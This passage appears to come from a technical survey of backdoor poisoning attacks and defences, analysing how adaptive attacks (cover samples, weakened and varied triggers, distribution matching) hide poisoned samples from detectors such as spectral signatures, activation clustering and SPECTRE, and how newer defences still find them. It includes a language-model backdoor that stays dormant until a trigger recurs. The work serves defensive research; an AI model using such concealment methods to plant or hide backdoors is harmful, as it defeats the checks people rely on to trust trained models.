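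The tests of adversarial embedding used a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, with two network designs, VGG and DenseNet. The defender filtered the training data with the attacker's network and trained a new network on what remained. For VGG on CIFAR-10, filtering by spectral signatures cut the attack success rate to 1.5% for an ordinary backdoor, but the rate was still 97.3% after adversarial embedding.

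The poisoned and clean samples overlapped less than that figure suggests. Poisoned samples made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 46% on the traffic signs, and the filter removes 1.5 times that share of the class. Removing as many samples at random would have left about 54% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 31% on the traffic signs. The filter left 47% and 63% in the two CIFAR-10 networks, fairly close to chance. But it left 54% and 69% in the traffic-sign networks, so the poisoned samples there must have tended to score lower than the clean ones. By the published counts, almost everything left in one of the traffic-sign target classes was poisoned. Removing the lowest-scoring samples instead of the highest would have caught most of that poison.

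Clustering gave similarly uneven results. Tan and Shokri used the adjusted Rand index to compare the two groups found by *k*-means with the true split between clean and triggered inputs. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random split. The table below includes a later attack that their work inspired.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary patch | Adversarial embedding | Distribution matching |
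|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

For two groups of about equal size, an index of 0.642 means roughly 90% of the samples are in the correct group. Adversarial embedding therefore hid the poison almost perfectly from *k*-means in one network but left most of it detectable in another. Tan and Shokri didn't report whether a new discriminator, trained after the attack, could still tell the groups apart.

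The defender in these tests also relied on a network the attacker had trained. The poisoned images were ordinary ones with a patch, so if the defender had trained a separate network on the same data, the filter would presumably have removed about 98% of the poison or more, as it did in the ordinary case.

### Matching the two distributions

The last column of the table comes from Doan, Lao and Li's *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (2021). They replaced the discriminator with a direct measure of the distance between the two groups of representations. Their trigger is faint noise that a generator network computes separately for each image, and they train the generator together with the classifier.

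The measure is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the points of one group to make it match the other. This is expensive to compute in hundreds of dimensions but easy on a line, where one can sort both groups and compare them in order. The usual shortcut is to project the points onto many random lines and average the results. Doan and colleagues use the rows $w_k$ of the last layer's weight matrix, scaled to unit length, as the lines:

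$$\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{W}\big(w_k\cdot h_{clean},\; w_k\cdot h_{trig}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes and $\mathcal{W}$ is the distance on a line. Apart from scale and bias, these projections are the class scores, so the measure does not capture differences in directions that don't affect the output. Doan and colleagues state a theorem that the measure is a valid distance between distributions, but this can't hold in general for ten lines in a 512-dimensional space, because two groups that differ only at right angles to all ten lines would have a distance of zero.

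Even so, the agreement between *k*-means and the true grouping fell to 0.1 or less in all four networks, so *k*-means could not use any gap left in the ignored directions. Without the distance term, the same faint trigger produced clearly separate clusters in t-SNE plots, so the overlap came from the training objective rather than the trigger's subtlety.

The concealment barely reduced performance. The attack success rate was about 99% on all four datasets tested, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94%, the same as for two attacks not designed to hide in the representation. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) also forced the representations of triggered and clean images together in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, using a trigger that alters less than 1% of an image's pixels.

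However, an attack that hides one difference between triggered and clean inputs may enlarge another. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) measures the distance between a backdoored task and the clean one, and describes matching representations, as Doan's attack does, as a way to lower one component of that distance. An attack can lower that component without reducing the overall distance if its triggered inputs become less likely to occur in the ordinary data.

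### Why ordinary training separates the groups

These attacks show that a network can represent triggered and clean inputs similarly while still responding to the trigger. They don't show whether poisoned data could lead ordinary training to the same result, since ordinary training has no loss term that rewards overlap. Qi and colleagues addressed this question in a 2023 ICLR paper, starting with two explanations of why the separation arises.

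One explanation for the separation is Tran's amplification argument, with the addition that training makes the trigger's signal stronger than changing the label requires. The other is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. It can fit the poisoned samples using the patch alone, so it is in effect learning two unrelated tasks. Nothing in training then pushes it to represent real birds and patched planes labeled "bird" alike.

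If both explanations are right, an attacker needs training data that penalise a strong trigger signal and prevent the network from classifying by the patch alone. Qi and colleagues use cover samples for both purposes. These are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. They add the trigger to images from all classes, then randomly choose which to relabel as the target class and which to keep as cover samples.

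The last layer's arithmetic shows why this works. Take two marked planes, A labelled "bird" and B labelled "plane", and suppose that the patch shifts both representations by the same vector *c*. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the margins by which the network prefers "plane" for the unmarked pictures. Fitting both labels requires

$$m_A \;<\; (w_{bird}-w_{plane})\cdot c \;<\; m_B$$

This is possible only if A looked less like a plane than B to begin with. With random labels, that condition is false for about half of such pairs, regardless of the shift's strength. The network must therefore make its response to the patch depend on other details of each picture, which Qi and colleagues expect to produce a more balanced mixture of trigger and ordinary features.

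The cover samples of the 2019 source-specific attack still allowed the network to learn a simple rule based on the source class. Random labels leave no such rule, so the backdoor should often fail, because a new marked plane resembles the planes labelled "plane" as much as those labelled "bird".

Qi and colleagues compensate by using weaker triggers in training than at test time. If the network has learned to place weakly marked images near the boundary between the two labels, the full trigger should move a new image well past it. They also vary the training trigger, giving different poisoned samples different patterns or different parts of one pattern, so the samples should scatter in several directions instead of forming a compact group. At test time the parts act together, much as the separate pixels did in Hayase's split attacks.

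### The two adaptive attacks

Qi and colleagues built two such attacks, Adaptive-Blend, which blends a faint image over the picture, and Adaptive-Patch, which uses patches. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples, averaged over three runs.

| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Silhouette score | 0.11 | 0.09 |
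| Poison removed by spectral signatures | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Poison removed by activation clustering | 0% | 0% |
| Poison removed by SCAn | 0% | 0% |
| Poison removed by SPECTRE | 6.9% | 0% |
| Lowest attack success rate after any of the four | 62.0% | 93.1% |

All six ordinary attacks in the same study had silhouette scores above 0.25. In t-SNE plots, the poisoned samples from the adaptive attacks mixed with the clean ones.

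A detector can fail even when the groups remain separate, so low removal rates don't show that the groups merged. Spectral signatures discarded about 4% of each class, so choosing at random would have caught about 4% of the poison. The rates of 10% and 13% are two to three times as high, so the top singular vector still carried some information about the poison. SPECTRE removed none of the Adaptive-Patch poison, which suggests that it was filtering the wrong class, since even a random choice within the right class would have caught a few poisoned samples.

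The patch attack's success might have come from its triggers, which differed from those of the ordinary patch attack it was compared with. Qi and colleagues therefore ran the same varied triggers without cover samples, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison while SCAn removed 92.0%. When Qi and colleagues added cover samples to an older attack that splits a trigger into separate pixels, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 64% to 10%, so the effect of cover samples isn't tied to one trigger.

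### What concealment costs

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues kept 150 poisoned samples in Adaptive-Blend and changed the number of cover samples.

| Cover samples | Attack success rate | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
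| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Up to about 200 cover samples, the attacker exchanges success for concealment. Beyond that there is nothing more to gain against SPECTRE, and the success rate keeps falling. (The last column sometimes exceeds the second, so differences of a few points are probably noise.)

The weaker and varied triggers also matter. With cover samples but the standard trigger throughout, the attack succeeded only 52.1% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 28% of the poisoned samples. With the modified triggers but no cover samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3%. So the cover samples did more to hide the poison, while the modified triggers restored much of the lost success. Using fewer poisoned samples was not enough to hide them, since SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary blended attack with only 50 poisoned samples.

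Adaptive-Blend works only within a limited range of poisoning rates. With 50 poisoned samples and as many cover samples, it succeeded on 18.1% of triggered images. With around 1,000 poisoned samples, the detectors began to find much more of the poison. Qi and colleagues explain that a pattern in so many images becomes statistically prominent, so the network learns a strong signal for it despite the cover samples. That may be true, but better detection doesn't show that the gap widened, because by the covariance formula a larger group adds more variance even if the gap stays the same.

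The drop in attack success rate also differs between attacks. Adaptive-Patch succeeded 97.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary patch. On traffic signs, it succeeded only 63.1% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary patch.

### How far the groups merged

To look for any remaining difference, Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to fit the flat boundary that best separates poisoned from clean members of the target class, then plotted each sample's distance from it. The two groups were much closer than in the ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed. Some of that difference could come from fitting and evaluating the boundary on the same samples, but with about 5,000 samples and only 64 dimensions, this effect should be small.

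The concealment also carries over only partly to other networks and datasets. In VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59% of Adaptive-Blend's poison and 53% of Adaptive-Patch's while discarding only about 4% of the clean images, so the trigger was visible in the direction of greatest variance. SPECTRE found nothing in the same networks, which again suggests that the problem was its choice of class. In MobileNet-V2, spectral signatures did slightly worse than chance. On traffic signs, they removed 43% and 74% of the two attacks' poison, but also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean images.

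These measurements all concern training samples, which carry the weaker triggers. The full trigger behaves differently. STRIP, the detector that blends a suspect image with clean ones and checks whether its label survives, caught only 21% of Adaptive-Patch's training samples. When Qi and colleagues used STRIP to screen test images instead, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the result depended on which trigger the attacker used:

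| Attack success rate | Triggered test images caught by STRIP |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.0% |
| 86.5% | 70.0% |
| 59.7% | 35.0% |
| 25.6% | 5.3% |

At full strength, the trigger still overrides the rest of the picture, which is what Tang and colleagues called trigger dominance. It became undetectable to STRIP only when it was too weak to work most of the time. Adaptive-Patch thus hides the poison in the training set without changing how the trigger acts when the attacker finally uses it. (For Adaptive-Blend the test is less informative, since STRIP also did poorly against the ordinary blended image.)

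The boundary plot, the ablations and the STRIP results suggest that, with cover samples, the network encodes a weaker trigger signal for the poisoned training samples, mixes it with ordinary features of the picture, and responds to it less reliably. Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs the trigger from the trained network and doesn't rely on separation, still cut Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2%.

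### Looking in other places

Qi and colleagues cautioned designers of defences about assuming latent separability. Several later defences kept the assumption but looked for the separation outside the last hidden layer.

Hou and colleagues found that the layer where poisoned and clean samples separate best varies, so a method that examines only the last layer can miss the separation. *TED++* (2025) describes a more specific pattern, in which activations from one class lie near a curved surface and poisoned samples gradually drift away from it before returning close to clean ones. TED, an earlier method that ranks an input's nearest neighbours at each layer, fails to detect this pattern, especially under the two adaptive attacks. *TED++* instead fits a thin tube around each class's surface and checks whether an input stays inside. If this description is right, poisoned samples that overlap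 with clean ones in the last layer can still be distinguishable in earlier layers.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, replaced the representation with influence, a training sample's effect on the network's parameters. Silhouette scores were on average 122% higher in this space. Across eight attacks and three datasets, the average attack success rate was 3.8% after filtering by influence and 47.2% after filtering by representation.

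Some arithmetic shows where the extra information could come from. For the last layer, a sample's gradient is

$$(p - y)\,h^T$$

where *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities and *y* has a 1 for the training label and 0 elsewhere. Two images with the same representation and the same label have the same *p*, and so the same gradient. If a patched plane and a bird coincide in the last hidden layer, only the gradients of earlier layers can tell them apart. An average gain of 122% also doesn't imply wide gaps everywhere. Applied to Adaptive-Patch's score of 0.09, it would give about 0.19, still below the ordinary blended image's 0.26.

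### Dominance in place of distance

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that distance is the wrong thing to measure because an attacker can reduce it directly. They ask how strongly one representation controls the output when mixed with another. Given a representation $v_b$ that the network labels *b* and another, $v_k$, that it labels *k*, their score is the smallest share β for which

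$$(1-\beta)\,v_b + \beta\,v_k$$

receives the label *k*. For a marked plane that the network calls a bird, the score says how much of, say, a truck's representation one must mix in before the answer becomes "truck".

In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the averages for two classes were 0.52 and 0.44. Triggered inputs averaged 0.65 with an ordinary patch backdoor, meaning they were unusually hard to override, and 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch, meaning they were unusually easy. This measurement doesn't depend on clusters, and it supports Qi's account of a weaker trigger signal. Suppressing the signal can also leave a trace, since 0.35 is as abnormal as 0.65.

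The full method needs no images. It reconstructs typical representations from the network itself, usually at a middle layer, and compares the scores with those of known clean networks. On each of four datasets, it detected at least 99.6% of the networks backdoored with either adaptive attack, with false-alarm rates of at most 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the distance between triggered images and clean images of the target class, and the method detected at least 99.7% of those. It detected only 74% and 86% in two tests against DRUPE, an attack on self-supervised networks that matches distributions much as Doan's does. The method detects backdoored networks but doesn't identify the poisoned training samples.

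### Removing the features that belong to the class

In December 2025, Yang, Miller and Kesidis introduced class subspace orthogonalization, which also examines finished networks, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Many detectors of this type compute a statistic for each class, such as the largest margin by which any input can make the network score that class above the others. A backdoor should make the target class's value stand out. But a class with very distinctive natural features can also have a high value, and a subtle trigger may raise the target class's value too little for it to stand out.

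The proposed remedy is to repeat the search while forbidding the use of the class's own features. Yang and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier in which the weights $w_k$ of a clean class are a combination of its training vectors. The target class's weights contain an additional term, α*b*, from a poisoned sample *b*. If one searches only among unit vectors *u* at right angles to all the clean training vectors of the class, then

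$$\max_u\, w_k\cdot u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for a clean class}\\ \lVert \alpha b_\perp\rVert & \text{for the target class}\end{cases}$$

where $b_\perp$ is the part of *b* that the class's own vectors can't reproduce. Every clean class drops to zero and the target class stands alone.

A strict version of this would fail in a real network, since 5,000 varied images can easily span all 512 dimensions of a representation and leave no direction to search. The practical version therefore uses ten clean images per class and penalises similarity to their features without forbidding it. It assumes that trigger features and class features are at least partly distinct. In eight ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity in the deepest layer measured was 0.21 to 0.63 between triggered images and clean members of the target class, and 0.50 to 0.77 among the clean members themselves.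 The similarity among clean members was higher in every attack.

Yang and colleagues tested the best version of their detector on ten networks per attack, running it five times on each. It identified Adaptive-Blend and its target class in 98% of runs. They also designed a trigger to defeat their own method, using pieces of a dog's face to make networks classify images as "dog". At the highest strength, the similarity between triggered images and dog images was 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 between dog images. The detector still succeeded in 90% of runs.

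Tan and Shokri's attack was much harder to detect. The original detector never found it, and the improved one found it in 40% of runs. At least against this detector, an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor better than one who uses Qi's poisoned data.

Cover samples also remained effective in a simpler form. Yang and colleagues tested a patch attack on one source class, adding correctly labelled triggered images from other classes, much as in the source-specific attack of 2019. The detector succeeded in 96% of runs without cover samples, 70% with as many cover samples as poisoned ones, and 46% with three times as many, while the attack success rate dropped only from 92% to 89%. SPECTRE removed all the poison in Qi's test of the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 but almost none in Adaptive-Blend, so which of the two attacks is harder to detect depends on the detector.

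## Measures of separation and why they disagree

Before testing their adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues ran six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples each. The table gives the silhouette score of the true groups and the share of poisoned samples that each detector removed.

| Trigger | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
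| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Hidden noise, different in each image | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Source-specific patch | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |

The three results in the last row can all be correct, even though they look contradictory, because the methods measure different things. The silhouette score suggests moderate separation, activation clustering found no triggered inputs, and SPECTRE found almost all of them.

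### One trigger, three results

The silhouette score uses the true labels, so it doesn't have to find the groups itself. Activation clustering has to find a split and then decide whether to act on it. In this test it removed a cluster only if it held less than 35% of its class. It removed no images, poisoned or clean, so no cluster in any class can have fallen below that threshold. 2-means probably split the target class into two large groups.

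The rough rule for *k*-means predicts this. The poisoned samples made up about 3% of the class, so the gap had to exceed 4.8 standard deviations for *k*-means to produce the true split. With 300 poisoned samples, the threshold falls to 3.5, and activation clustering removed 85.3% of the poison. It also discarded 16.1% of the clean images. That is about 8,000 images, more than the target class contains, so it must have removed images from clean classes too.

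SPECTRE benefited from whitening, but it also had an easier task. It removed a fixed number of samples, here 225, from the class it scored as most suspicious, without deciding whether that class was poisoned. Its 96.4% therefore measures how well it ranked the samples, whereas activation clustering got 0% because it decided not to remove any.

Such decisions tend to be all or nothing. Each figure in the table averages three runs, and several are close to one third or two thirds. Activation clustering's 33.3% on the label-consistent attack could come from removing all the poison in one run and none in the other two. If so, the figure doesn't mean that a third of the poisoned samples were separate.

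Spectral signatures also rank samples without deciding which are poisoned, and their results put the attacks in nearly the same order as the silhouette scores, with only two out of place. But this agreement is fragile. When the number of poisoned samples rose to 300, the share that spectral signatures removed fell from 63.5% to 19.3% for the hidden noise, while SPECTRE still removed 99.7%. More poison should have made the gap between clean and poisoned samples easier to detect.

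The order of the detectors also changes with the dataset. The next table follows the blended trigger across three datasets, with 0.3% of the data poisoned each time. (The ImageNet version blends in random noise, because the original image was too weak a trigger there.)

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 89.0% | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Removed by spectral signatures | 53.8% | 70.9% | 21.4% |
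| Removed by activation clustering | 0% | 84.8% | 0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% | 0% | 100% |

SPECTRE's zero on the traffic signs probably means that it selected the wrong class out of 43, although those results alone would suggest that activation clustering detects the separation and SPECTRE doesn't.

### What a silhouette score of 0.26 amounts to

A score of 0.26 sounds like a weak separation, but the number depends heavily on how many directions the data vary in. Suppose that both groups vary equally in *d* directions and that their means are *g* standard deviations apart. The average distance between two members of a group is then about $\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations, and between members of different groups about $\sqrt{2d+g^2}$. This gives

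$$s \approx 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g^2/(2d)}}$$

When two groups are five standard deviations apart, a threshold can put more than 99% of each on the correct side. Their silhouette score is about 0.33 in ten dimensions but only 0.09 in 64, the size of the last hidden layer in Qi's main experiments. Each extra direction adds distance both within and between the groups, so the gap has less effect on the score. If the representations varied equally in all 64 directions, the groups would have to be about ten standard deviations apart to score 0.26. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

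Under the formula, the adaptive attacks' scores of 0.09 and 0.11 could also occur with almost perfect separation along one direction. Qi's plot of distances from the best flat boundary is better evidence that the clean and triggered groups had moved closer together.

Averaging also hides how the poisoned samples score. If 0.26 is the usual mean over the whole class, the 5,000 clean samples determine nearly all of it. The clean samples could average 0.25 and the 150 poisoned ones 0.60, or the clean samples 0.27 and the poisoned ones −0.07. In the second case, the typical poisoned sample lies closer to the clean samples than to the other poisoned ones. Qi and colleagues give the score's range as 0 to 1, but the formula they use ranges from −1 to 1, and scattered poisoned samples would score below 0.

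A silhouette score computed on clusters found by 2-means is a different quantity, because the algorithm fits the division to the points. A bell-shaped cloud of points in ten dimensions, which has no groups, scores about 0.06 when cut in half, close to the 0.08 that Chen and colleagues reported for clean zeros in 2018.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), which attacks a classifier of network traffic, mixes up the two uses. It divides the inputs that the network classifies as benign into different numbers of clusters and reports silhouette scores from 0.62 to 0.73. The division into two clusters scores lowest, which the paper takes as a sign that triggered inputs are hard to tell from benign ones. But the scores are calculated without the true groups, so two well-formed clusters that each mix both kinds of input would score just as high as two pure ones. The paper's plots of the two clusters, which show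 both kinds of input mixed together, are more relevant evidence.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it computes | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional plot | Positions after projection | True labels, to colour the points | Gaps that the projection discards |
| Silhouette score | Distances within and between groups | True labels, or clusters found by an algorithm | A gap along one direction among many |
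| Distance between means | Length of the average shift | True labels | How far each group spreads |
| Fisher's ratio | Squared gap divided by variance, along the best direction | True labels and enough samples to estimate covariances | Groups with the same mean |
| Linear probe | Accuracy of a flat boundary | True labels, with some samples held out | Groups that only a curved boundary separates |
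| Distance between distributions | Any difference in where points fall | True labels and a choice of scale | Differences much finer or coarser than that scale |
| Feature correlations | Products of activations | Clean samples for reference | Small differences, because there are so many products to estimate |

The distance between means is the simplest of these measures and the hardest to interpret. Doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the weights that follow doubles the distance without changing the network's outputs. A distance of 68, as in Tran's bird class, therefore means little unless we also know how spread out the activations are within each group.

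The silhouette score survives a uniform change of scale but not one that stretches some directions more than others. The network can undo that kind of change in its last layer too. Fisher's ratio and the best possible linear probe don't depend on such stretching. For a direction *u*, Fisher's ratio is

$$\frac{(u\cdot\Delta)^2}{u^T(\Sigma_D+\Sigma_W)\,u}$$

and the measure takes the direction that makes it largest. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain whitening, the means are 5 apart along the narrow axis, and the ratio is 25/2, or 12.5. If the same shift lay along the broad axis, it would be 25/200, or 0.125. The distance between the means is 5 in both cases. The silhouette score of the first case, in which the groups barely overlap, is only about 0.12.

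A probe's overall accuracy is misleading when the groups differ greatly in size. With 150 poisoned samples among 5,150, a probe that labels everything "clean" is right 97% of the time. Accuracy has to be computed for each group separately and then averaged, which would give this probe 50%.

Unequal groups also trouble measures that treat the poison as one cluster. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how well attacks hide, points out that such measures are hard to interpret when poisoned samples are few or fall into separate groups by source class. It compares each source class with the clean target class instead:

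$$\frac{S(B)+S(P)}{\lVert\mu_B-\mu_P\rVert}$$

Here *B* is the clean target class, *P* is the poisoned samples from one source class, and *S* is the average distance of a group's members from their mean. Low values mean clear separation. Suppose marked planes lie 5 units to one side of the birds, marked trucks lie 5 units to the other, and *S* is 1 for each group. The poisoned samples as a whole then have the same mean as the birds, so comparing the two whole groups suggests complete overlap. Compared with the birds separately, planes and trucks each score 0.4. The measure still uses plain distances, so it shares the silhouette score's weakness in many dimensions.

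Distances between distributions can in principle register any difference. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function *k* that is large when two points are close together. For *n* clean and *m* poisoned samples it is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

so it compares similarity within the groups with similarity across them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies it to images, to check how visible a trigger is, and splits the original images in half to get a baseline. The same calculation works on representations, but the baseline needs care. Each sample counts as similar to itself, which pushes the estimate above zero even for identical distributions, by an amount proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*m*. For 150 samples against 4,850 this excess is nearly nine times as large as for two halves of 2,500.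 A fair baseline for 150 poisoned samples is 150 randomly chosen clean ones.

Beatrix uses correlations between features, which can distinguish groups whose means are the same. However, correlations require estimating many more quantities than means do. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,080 distinct products of two activations, and a layer of 512 has more than 131,000.

### Dominance over the output

In BARBIE, Zhang and colleagues measure dominance instead of distance. They define β as the share of another class's representation that one must mix in to change the network's prediction.

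In the last hidden layer the score has a simple form. Scores for the classes mix in the same proportions as the representations do. Let $m_b$ be the margin by which the network prefers class *b* to class *k* on the first representation, and $m_k$ the margin by which it prefers *k* to *b* on the second. If no third class interferes, the answer changes when $(1-\beta)m_b=\beta m_k$, so

$$\beta=\frac{m_b}{m_b+m_k}$$

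A score of 0.65 would mean that the first margin is nearly twice the second. In the last hidden layer, the measure therefore depends only on class scores, so two groups could have the same β and still lie far apart in directions that don't affect the output. A difference in β does show that their representations differ. The formula doesn't hold for earlier layers, because the rest of the network isn't linear.

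A backdoor can raise or lower the score. Zhang and colleagues compared one clean network with four backdoored ones, using 100 sets of ten CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary patch raised the target class's average, and Adaptive-Patch lowered it. A trigger generated separately for each image lowered it most, from 0.52 to 0.17, perhaps because each pattern works only on its own image. With a source-specific patch, the source class had the abnormal average, which was 0.32 compared with 0.44 in the clean network. A detector that flagged only high scores would have missed three of the four backdoors.

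The full method works with representations that it reconstructs from the network. Let $L_k(v)$ be the loss when the remaining layers should answer *k* for the representation *v*, and let *K* be the number of classes. The method finds two vectors for each class:

$$v_k^{ord}=\arg\min_v L_k(v),\qquad v_k^{iso}=\arg\min_v\Big(L_k(v)-\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}L_j(v)\Big)$$

In a backdoored network, the ordinary vector for "bird" would mix bird features with trigger features. The isolated vector must also lower every other class's score, which Zhang and colleagues expect to make the trigger features more prominent. The method then mixes the isolated vector of one class with the ordinary vector of another and records β for every pair. Without the second reconstruction, average detection fell from about 97% to 41% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 99% on traffic signs.

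In the main tests, the method estimated the normal range of scores from 60 clean networks per dataset. Zhang and colleagues widen this range to reduce false alarms, which otherwise affected 16% to 22% of clean networks. The wider range causes some missed detections, and the blended source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 was found only 84% of the time. When the reference networks were instead trained on pictures of clothing, average detection on CIFAR-10 was 79%, and for one source-specific attack it was 43%. A dominance score is harder to evade than a distance, but it has no natural zero, so its normal range must first be estimated from clean networks.

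### Which layer to measure

Zhang and colleagues got their best results from middle layers. They suggest that early layers don't yet capture enough of an image's content and that late layers mix it with information about the label. In *FLARE*, Hou and colleagues concluded that the best layer varies with the attack after plotting 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 10% of them poisoned, at shallow, middle and deep layers. With all-to-all labels, samples poisoned with a patch stood apart at layers 6 and 10 but much less so at deeper layers, while those poisoned with WaNet stood apart at almost no layer.

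These plots show the whole dataset rather than a single class, which affects the result for the deep layers. In an all-to-all attack, the triggered samples carry ten different labels. By the last hidden layer, the network has to map triggered planes to the region it classifies as cars and triggered cars to the region it classifies as birds, so the triggered samples can't form one cluster in a plot of the whole dataset. Each class could still contain its own separate triggered group.

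FLARE combines activations from all the hidden layers. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations, and the method keeps the most unusual value in each grid, judged by the averages and variances that the network stores from training. It joins these values into one long vector per image, reduces the vectors with UMAP and divides the dataset in two with a density-based algorithm. It treats the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of densities as poisoned. If the clean images split by class, it drops the deepest layers one at a time until those images form a single cluster. The table compares FLARE with activation clustering on the last hidden layer.

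| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Found by activation clustering | Found by FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target class | 99.5% | 100% |
| Blended image, one target class | 0% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 0% | 100% |
| Patch, all-to-all | 0.04% | 100% |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 0% | 95.8% |
| WaNet, random labels | 0.3% | 80.5% |

The fifth row shows that poisoned samples can be separable from clean ones even when a plot doesn't show it. The poisoned WaNet samples looked mixed with the clean ones in most layers, yet FLARE detected nearly all of them. It also detected 92.1% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned samples, but with 10% of the dataset poisoned, far above the rates at which Qi's attacks are hardest to detect.

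A null result in one layer therefore doesn't rule out separation in the others. Each layer receives only what earlier layers pass on, so later layers can make the difference between triggered and clean images easier to detect, but they can't add information about it or restore what has been erased. At the input, anyone who knows the trigger can fully distinguish the two groups. An early layer may separate them simply because a patch changes nearby activations, as it would in a network trained without poisoned data. Passing the same images through a clean network would show how much of the separation the backdoor accounts for.

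### Equal entropy, different distributions

Some work tries to show by theory that no measure could find a difference. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, add a counter to a language model so that its backdoor stays dormant until the trigger has appeared a set number of times, 500 in their experiments. They argue that the dormant network's representations are indistinguishable from a clean network's. The argument uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

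$$H(Z)=-\sum_z P(z)\log P(z)$$

If the two networks' representations have nearly the same distribution, their entropies differ by at most a small ε. Ding and colleagues treat this bound as a guarantee that every detector's advantage is small, and that detection approaches random guessing as ε goes to zero.

A small entropy gap doesn't show that clean and backdoored representations have similar distributions. Similar distributions have similar entropies, at least when the number of possible values is limited, but the converse is false because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which values they belong to. Suppose clean representations take the values A and B with probability one half each, and backdoored ones take C and D with probability one half each. Both have an entropy of one bit, so the gap is zero, but a detector that checks for C or D is always right.

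With continuous data, too, moving every point by the same vector leaves the entropy unchanged, however far the points move. A trigger that did this to the representations would create the shift in the mean that spectral signatures rely on, but the entropy gap would be zero.

The quantity that does limit every detector is the total variation distance, *TV*. Given one sample that is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible detector is right with probability (1 + *TV*)/2. Ding and colleagues use this distance elsewhere in the paper, together with Pinsker's inequality:

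$$TV^2\le\tfrac12 D_{KL}$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the divergence between two sets of representations were 0.02, *TV* would be at most 0.1 and no detector could be right more than 55% of the time on a single sample. That would be a real guarantee, but they apply the inequality to the networks' outputs. Outputs can agree while the representations behind them differ.

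The condition would also be hard to check. The proposed method is to estimate the distributions with histograms or something similar, but the model's representations have 768 dimensions, so even two bins per dimension would give $2^{768}$ cells. The comparison is also between two networks, while latent separability concerns triggered and clean inputs in one network. The dormant backdoor may still be well hidden, because the added module masks the trigger words until it activates. In that case, the masking would explain why the backdoor is hidden without any need for the entropy bound.

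### What to report

Anyone who claims that triggered and clean inputs separate should state which two groups were compared, at which layer, and with how many samples in each. They should also state whether the measure used the true labels and whether the triggered inputs were training samples or test images, since trigger strength can differ between the two. The scores for the two groups should be reported side by side, because an average over the class mostly reflects the clean majority. For a detector, the report should also include what the defender had to supply and how many triggered samples a random removal of the same size would have caught.

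Every measure of separation also needs a baseline. Repeating the calculation on an equally small random group of clean samples shows how much separation arises by chance, and running the same triggered images through a clean network shows how much the trigger causes without a backdoor. For the blended trigger, Qi and colleagues report the group sizes, state that they used true labels, and give averages over three runs. They also disclose that each detector's result is the better of two training set-ups. A fuller account would add the silhouette score of the 150 poisoned samples alone and a probe's accuracy on held-out samples, averaged over the two groups, with both measured at several layers.

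## From 2024: triggered prompts in language models

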